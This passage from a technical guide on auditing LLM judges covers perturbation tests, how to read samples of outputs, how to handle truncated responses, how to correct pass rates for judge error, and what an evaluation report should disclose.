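Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran an early set of these tests, called FBI, in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to several hundred questions and then damaged them in 22 ways, for example by changing a number, using the wrong formula, removing an important fact or ignoring a required format. Graduate students checked the edits. The final set had 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 were worse than the originals and 516 were harmless rewrites.

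The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, a model trained for grading. The paper reports that even the best models and prompts missed over half of the quality drops on average. The share missed varied considerably by prompt. With the five prompts for scoring a single answer without a reference, GPT-4-Turbo missed 48% when it explained its score without a rubric and 58% to 69% with the other four. Mistakes in calculation and reasoning were the easiest to catch.

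Two kinds of edit come closest to producing an incomplete response. In 69 answers, the edit removed a fact that was critical to the answer. In 100 others, it made the answer do less than the question explicitly asked. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score after each kind of edit, and how often its score changed after a harmless rewrite.

| Prompt | Fact removed | Did less than asked | Harmless rewrite |
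|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 6% | 32% | 17% |
| Explanation, then score | 36% | 57% | 29% |
| Explanation, then score, with a rubric | 1% | 8% | 4% |

With a rubric, GPT-4-Turbo missed 99% of the removed facts and 92% of the answers that did too little. Without a rubric, asking for an explanation appears to help the judge detect many more flaws, but it also made the score change more often when nothing was wrong. For removed facts, the detection rate with an explanation was only 7 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When the judge gave only a score, harmless rewrites changed it more often than missing facts lowered it. The harmless rewrites came from different answers, so the comparison is rough.

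The rubric's poor result may be partly due to its scale, which ran only from 1 to 3. A judge can detect a small fault but have no suitable lower score to give. Extending the scale to 5 helped slightly.

Giving the judge the undamaged answer as a reference helped less with omissions than with other errors. The judge still gave a perfect 10 to 52% of the answers that lacked a critical fact, compared with 11% of all damaged factual answers.

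Doddapaneni and colleagues also looked for cases in which the explanation mentioned an error but the score stayed the same. When GPT-4-Turbo explained its score without a rubric, 904 damaged answers kept their score, and the explanations for 140 of them mentioned a mistake. None of those 140 involved a removed fact. GPT-3.5-Turbo checked the explanations for any mention of a mistake, not specifically the planted one, so 140 is probably higher than the number of planted errors GPT-4-Turbo noticed.

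Another prompt told the judge to assess factual answers for fabricated content. The judge left the score unchanged for 68 of the 69 answers with a removed fact, but in 20 of those cases its explanation reported some error. A judge asked only about fabrication has a fair reason not to lower its score for an omission, but an evaluator who reads only the scores would miss whatever the judge noticed.

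These judges are long out of date, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. However, Fox and colleagues' 2026 results show that the weakness on omissions has persisted.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for perturbation testing. Given a dataset and a judge, the tool generates altered responses, lets a person accept, edit or reject them, and reports how the judge performed. One test rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses. Others change only the layout, wording or length, or resubmit the response unchanged.

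The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Persuade contains student essays graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to harmful requests, which the judge marks as acceptable or not. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected verdict.

| Change to the response | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
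| None (repeated) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (three versions) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Correct verdict reversed | Not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout harm judges more than changes in meaning, but their figures don't establish this because they measure agreement with an expected verdict, not with the judge's own first verdict. A judge that graded the original essay wrongly would also score poorly on the reformatted one, even if the new layout had no effect. On Persuade, the judges matched the expected grade about as rarely on unchanged essays as on reformatted ones. They did best on paraphrased essays, which is hard to explain as a response to wording.

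The bottom row is more relevant here. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected verdict on only half of the responses whose correct verdict had reversed, which is what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. But the test used only about ten items per benchmark, and the four judges' scores ranged from 30% to 70%, so it is weak evidence about the judges, though it demonstrates the tool well.

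A fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, used records of AI agents at work. When 16 records were edited so that they broke the grading rules, three judges caught 14 of them and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Opus replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning had often not matched the score it returned in early trials on these records.

### Faulty edits

If an edit doesn't do what the evaluator intended, a mistake in the test is counted against the judge. People had to correct 14 of the 16 damaged AgentHarm records, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes described a change correctly and then failed to make it.

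Ludwick and Hsiao set three conditions for a valid test case: the planned edit suits the criterion, the model made the edit, and the expected change in score follows for that particular text. Their tool, SANE, designs tests from a description of the judge, while the Judge Reliability Harness applies a fixed list of tests. Without human review, only 57% of SANE's planned cases and 61% of the harness's met all three conditions, according to a panel of GPT-5.2 calls. The harness more often planned an edit that didn't suit the criterion, and SANE more often failed to make the edit it had planned.

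A valid test can't show which judge is better if nearly every judge passes it. Ludwick and Hsiao used the valid cases from both tools to rank 11 judges on how well they could tell whether a summary was faithful to its source, then compared the rankings with the judges' results on human-labelled summaries. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness, where most judges passed most tests. Ludwick and Hsiao were evaluating their own tool, SANE, on a single criterion, and it had three times as many cases as the harness.

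Edits meant to be harmless need as much checking as harmful ones. In Chen and colleagues' study of scientific claims, three people read 190 edits meant to preserve the meaning, and only 96 were usable. When a model padded sentences with extra words, it sometimes added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim sound better established. Better instructions didn't stop this, but a program that searched for such phrases mostly did. The readers also disagreed about whether adding a short description of something changes a claim. An evaluator who wants a simple control can start with changes to layout or word order, on which the readers almost always agreed.

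A cut that removes nothing required is another kind of faulty edit. In the constructed example, 60 of the 300 cuts were harmless. Counting them as harmful would have lowered the detection rate from 64% to 54% and penalised the judge for 51 correct passes. The evaluator therefore has to record which requirements survive each cut. For real responses, a person may need some time to do this, even though no one has to grade the responses.

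### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because a deletion can leave a trace, such as a sentence that begins "It also" when "it" no longer refers to anything. They may also be harder to find, because researchers often tell a model to hide the fault. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, a model rated how subtle each planted error was, and the software rewrote the obvious ones up to three times. When a model leaves out the advice about a doctor without being told to, its response may also be poor in other ways, which gives the judge more reasons to fail it.

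For omissions, results from planted and natural faults roughly agree. Judges scored not far above chance both on the omissions Fox and colleagues planted and on DeLucia and colleagues' medical answers, which were incomplete without any editing. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because the tasks differ. A detection rate from planted faults is still a poor estimate of how many natural faults a judge will catch. It is better suited to comparing two judges, or two prompts for the same judge, on the same edits.

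The edits have to be the same, because results depend heavily on which model wrote them. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new flawed answers to 200 questions for which GPT-4o had already written some. Both models had the same instructions, and the automatic check rated their errors as about equally subtle. Yet all seven judges did worse on Claude's errors, by 17.8 points on average across the conditions tested. The drop averaged about 33 points for invented facts and 9 for omissions.

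The judges ranked in the same order for invented facts. For omissions, the correlation between rankings was only 0.25, although the judges' scores on Claude's omissions were too close together to give a stable ranking.

Three of the four tests can avoid this problem, because a program can cut a response, delete a marked sentence or swap in another answer without a model writing any text. Only the rephrasing test requires new text, and the evaluator can have two different models write it and check whether the false-alarm rate changes.

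## Using the checks in an evaluation run

An evaluator can't run every check on every response, and doesn't need to. The checks that take the least effort should come first, partly because the faults they catch, if missed, can later look like signs of a bad judge or a bad model.

### The order of the checks

| Stage | Check | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Before judging | Stop reasons, response lengths, and whether the judge's prompt contains the whole response | Program |
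| Before judging | A few raw responses from every condition | Person |
| During judging | Required fields, such as a quotation for each requirement, and the judge's own stop reason | Program |
| After judging | Passes whose rationales share little with the response | Program, then person |
| After judging | A random sample of verdicts and rationales | Person |
| After judging | Perturbation tests | Program and judge |

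A condition here is one combination of answering model, language and prompt template.

The checks before judging need complete records. For example, a program can check that the judge receives the whole response by searching the judge's prompt for it, but only if the evaluator saved both the full response and the exact prompt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls missing context in the logs the most common obstacle to log analysis.

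In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends trial runs on part of the data before the full run. Fifty questions per model are usually enough to show that a token limit suits one model but cuts off another's output.

This order saves money because each stage costs more than the one before. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 responses reached the token limit. An evaluator who notices this before judging only has to regenerate those responses. Noticing it afterwards also means paying for 1,500 judge calls twice and losing any time people spent reading the rationales.

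The order also prevents misdiagnosis. If a script has truncated the responses, someone who checks the pass rates first will blame the answering model, and someone who reads the rationales first may blame the judge. Ballı compared how the three judges tokenize Turkish and searched their technical reports for an explanation before reading the truncated Turkish answers.

During judging, a program should reject any output that lacks a required field. Rerunning the judge may not help. In the dental-coach evaluation, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, the local judges ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most randomness, and reruns gave the same unusable outputs. Gemma 4 31B had only 137 missing scores out of 8,400, but they affected 125 of the 1,200 responses. Dropping all of those responses would have lost about a tenth of the data, so the evaluators excluded each one only from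 the criteria on which it lacked a score.

An evaluator who finds bad rationales after judging will probably want to rewrite the judge's prompt. The new prompt needs testing on responses that weren't used to write it, because it may fix only the examples that led to the change.

### How many items to read

If a fault affects a share *p* of the items, and a person reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty item is:

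> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of items with the fault | Chance that 20 items include one | Items needed for a 95% chance | Items needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 99.9% | 9 | 13 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 | 459 |

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition before calculating any statistics. This assumes that the fault affects 30% of items, in which case reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item. Ballı took the 30% from the string-comparison experiment and considers it cautious, because the real fault had affected every item.

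Reading 15 to 20 items is enough to find faults that affect much of a condition, as a badly set token limit or a script that shortens text usually does. It isn't enough to find occasional faults reliably. If a judge only restates the question in 5% of its rationales, someone who reads 20 has about a one in three chance of seeing no such rationale. Even after 20 clean items, a fault could plausibly affect up to 14% of the rest.

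The items have to come from every condition. Suppose a script cuts off every response in one of 20 equal conditions, which is 5% of the total. Twenty responses drawn at random from the whole run have a 64% chance of including a cut-off response, while drawing one from each condition guarantees it. When there are many conditions, it is reasonable to read only seven responses from each, since that gives a 99% chance of catching a fault that affects half of a condition's responses. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises the fault, which is easy for "Cover it with" but harder for missing medical advice.

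Twenty items are too few to estimate how common a fault is. One faulty item in 20 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 25%. If a program can recognise a fault, it's better to count it in the whole dataset. Ballı recommends reporting the average length for each condition, the share of wrong answers that are identical to the correct one, and the share that begin with a conversational opening or have fewer than three words. If about 10% or more of the items in a condition are faulty, Ballı would fix or exclude that condition before calculating results.

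Ballı presents these thresholds as a worked example, and they need adjusting. Correct answers in HaluEval, the English benchmark in the same study, average 2.2 words, so the three-word rule would flag many correct ones. Ballı reports not having read HaluEval's items by the same protocol. Even a single-digit fault rate can matter. If 8% of one model's responses are faulty and none of another's are, the fault can easily determine which model scores higher.

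*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests deliberately choosing some of the transcripts to read after judging. The selection would include samples from each score category, runs that hit a token limit, and extra cases from rare but important groups. This is a good way to find faults, but it distorts estimates of how common they are. Suppose 5% of responses reached the token limit, and a reader checks 30 of those and 30 others, finding 12 false passes in the first group and 3 in the second. The false-pass rate in the combined sample is 25%, but weighting each group by its share of all responses gives an estimate of 11.5%.

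### What to do with flagged responses

Some flagged responses have an obvious fix. If a script shortened the response, the evaluator should restore the full text and have it judged again. If the judge ran out of tokens, the evaluator should raise its limit. A response that stops because the answering model reached its own limit is harder to handle.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A finishes 80 responses, 72 of which pass, and reaches the limit on the other 20. Model B finishes all 100, and 80 pass. On the 80 questions that A finished, B passes 70. With a higher limit, A passes 12 of the 20 it had not finished.

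| Treatment of A's 20 truncated responses | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failed | 72% | 80% | B |
| Exclude from A's results only | 90% | 80% | A |
| Exclude those questions for both models | 90% | 87.5% | A |
| Regenerate with a higher limit | 84% | 80% | A |
| Report separately | 72% pass, 8% fail, 20% cut off | 80% pass, 20% fail | Left open |

*Scoring them as failed* is fair if users face the same limit.

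*Regenerating* the unfinished responses is the best choice if the evaluation is meant to measure what the models can do. The new length limit must apply to both models. If the models' outputs vary from run to run, the evaluator should regenerate every response, including those that finished. Otherwise, a question whose answers vary in length gets a second chance at a short answer when its first answer is cut off.

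*Excluding* the responses is fair when the cause is unrelated to the question, such as a network failure, and the evaluator drops the question for both models. Length limits rarely meet the first condition, because hard questions often get long answers. In the example, excluding the responses only from A's results compares A on 80 mostly easier questions with B on all 100, which turns A's 8-point deficit into a 10-point lead.

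Exclusion also affects published results. When Garg and Sagtani calculated their models' accuracy on MMLU, they left out responses in which the program found no answer letter. The smallest model had more than twice as many of these as the largest. The reported gap between the two models was 28.9 points, and counting the omitted responses as wrong would have widened it to about 31.

*Reporting them separately* is always honest, but it may not show which model is better. In the example, A's true pass rate could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Separate reporting is a good addition to whichever treatment produces the main score.

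Dubois and colleagues say that whether to exclude, fill in or keep incomplete records depends on the purpose of the analysis. In their example, about cyberattack exercises, they removed incomplete runs at the start. An evaluator who did the same while looking for truncated responses could delete the evidence of truncation.

It's also important to decide which responses to include before seeing the scores. In the dental-coach evaluation, the panel of judges found no clear winner, so the evaluators decided which model to send to experts by counting the comparisons each one led. The fully trained Granite model led Qwen in 29 of 35 comparisons with truncated responses included and 26 of 35 without them. The evaluators disclose that they chose this tie-breaker after seeing the results, but that matters less here because Granite led either way.

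### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Even when every response is intact, the judge will pass some bad responses and fail some good ones. If people grade a sample of the same responses, an evaluator can estimate both error rates and correct the overall pass rate.

The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good responses that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad responses that it fails. The observed pass rate includes good responses that the judge rightly passed and bad ones that it wrongly passed:

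> observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 responses, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The corrected pass rate is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. About 727 responses are therefore good, and the judge passes 691 of them. It also passes 109 of the other 273, which are bad, for a total of 800.

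With these error rates, the observed figure is too high when the true rate is below 0.89 and too low when it is above. The judge also shrinks every true difference between models to 55% of its size, which makes the models look more alike.

The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge grades a limited sample of responses and because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that covers both sources of uncertainty. If people had graded 100 good and 100 bad responses in the example, the 95% interval would be 0.64–0.82. Having the judge grade 10,000 responses instead of 1,000 would only narrow the interval to 0.66–0.82, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human grades.

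Those 200 grades might be more useful without the judge. If people graded 200 of the model's responses chosen at random and found 73% good, the interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.79, which is narrower than with the correction. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, Lee and colleagues found that the human labels alone would have been more precise for all seven judges on their chart. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough as a judge for the correction to be more precise.

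Correction makes more sense when the evaluator can reuse the human grades. Lee and colleagues show that correction still works if the new responses are better or worse on average than the human-graded ones, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### When the correction fails

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with the model being judged. Suppose a judge catches 90% of responses with a false statement but only 30% of those with an omission. If half of model A's bad responses have omissions and half have false statements, the judge's specificity for A is 0.60. If five-sixths of model B's bad responses have omissions and the rest have false statements, its specificity for B is 0.40.

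Suppose both models have the true pass rate of 0.73 from the example above, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. The judge passes 80% of A's responses and 85% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 0.73 for A and 0.83 for B, which widens B's false lead from 5 points to 10.

A shared correction divides the observed difference between the models by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*. As long as *J* is positive, the correction can't change which model leads. If the judge has ranked the models wrongly, the correction makes the mistake look larger.

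*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as judge, the raw results put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. A shared correction widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, the deficit was 11.5 points before correction and 21.8 after. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so it barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones.

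Garg and Sagtani's results show how to detect some of these cases. A judge with the same error rates for every model can only shrink the true difference between two models. On MedQA, the largest Gemma 4 model beat the smallest by 40.4 points when a program compared their answers with the key, but by 50.7 points according to the judge, so the judge's error rates must have differed between the models. On MMLU, the gap between the judge's scores and the program's ranged from 11 to 24 points, but a single pair of error rates fits all four models closely. A varying gap therefore doesn't by itself rule out a shared correction.

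To remove the bias, people can grade a sample of each model's responses and calculate the judge's error rate separately for each model, but the corrected result can be too uncertain to use. In the biology comparison, with Mistral Large as judge, separate corrections gave a range of −63.5 to +52.8 points for the difference between the models.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++. It starts from the pass rate in the human-graded sample of that model's responses, then adjusts for the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the responses and its pass rate on that sample. It gives the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still did not include the true difference of 4.8. When *J* is near zero for one of the models, no correction is reliable, and the evaluator needs a better judge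 or more human grading.

A similar *J* for both models doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate either. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal, and the difference in Mistral Large's *J* between them was within the margin of error. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### What a published evaluation should disclose

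There is no settled standard for reporting these checks. When NIST, the US standards agency, requested comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The table combines recommendations from several of the works above with a few that follow from the earlier examples.

| Subject | What to disclose |
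|---|---|
| Set-up | Versions, providers and settings of the answering models and the judge; the full judge prompt; the version of the code |
| Length limits | Token limits for the answering models and the judge; the share of each model's responses that reached them; any shortening by a script |
| Reading | How many responses and rationales people read in each condition, how they chose them, and what faults they found |
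| Flagged responses | The number for each model, how the evaluator treated them, when the evaluator chose that treatment, and the scores under at least one alternative |
| Judge's errors | Sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals; the number of human grades and who gave them |
| Scores | Raw and corrected pass rates, the correction method, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include |

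Reporting the judge's errors separately for each model is probably the most expensive item, because it requires human grades for every model. An evaluator who can't afford that can still publish the raw pass rates, but should say that the judge's errors may differ between models and avoid ranking models with similar scores. Fiedler similarly advises making a weaker claim when the diagnostics are poor, rather than switching to whichever method gives the most favourable result.

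The evaluator should also keep the complete logs. The International Network asks for records of both the answering model's work and the judge's, and publishing them lets other people repeat the checks. If the logs can't be published because future models might train on the test questions, the evaluator can give them to an outside reviewer and publish a small sample of responses with their verdicts and rationales, including some that the checks flagged.
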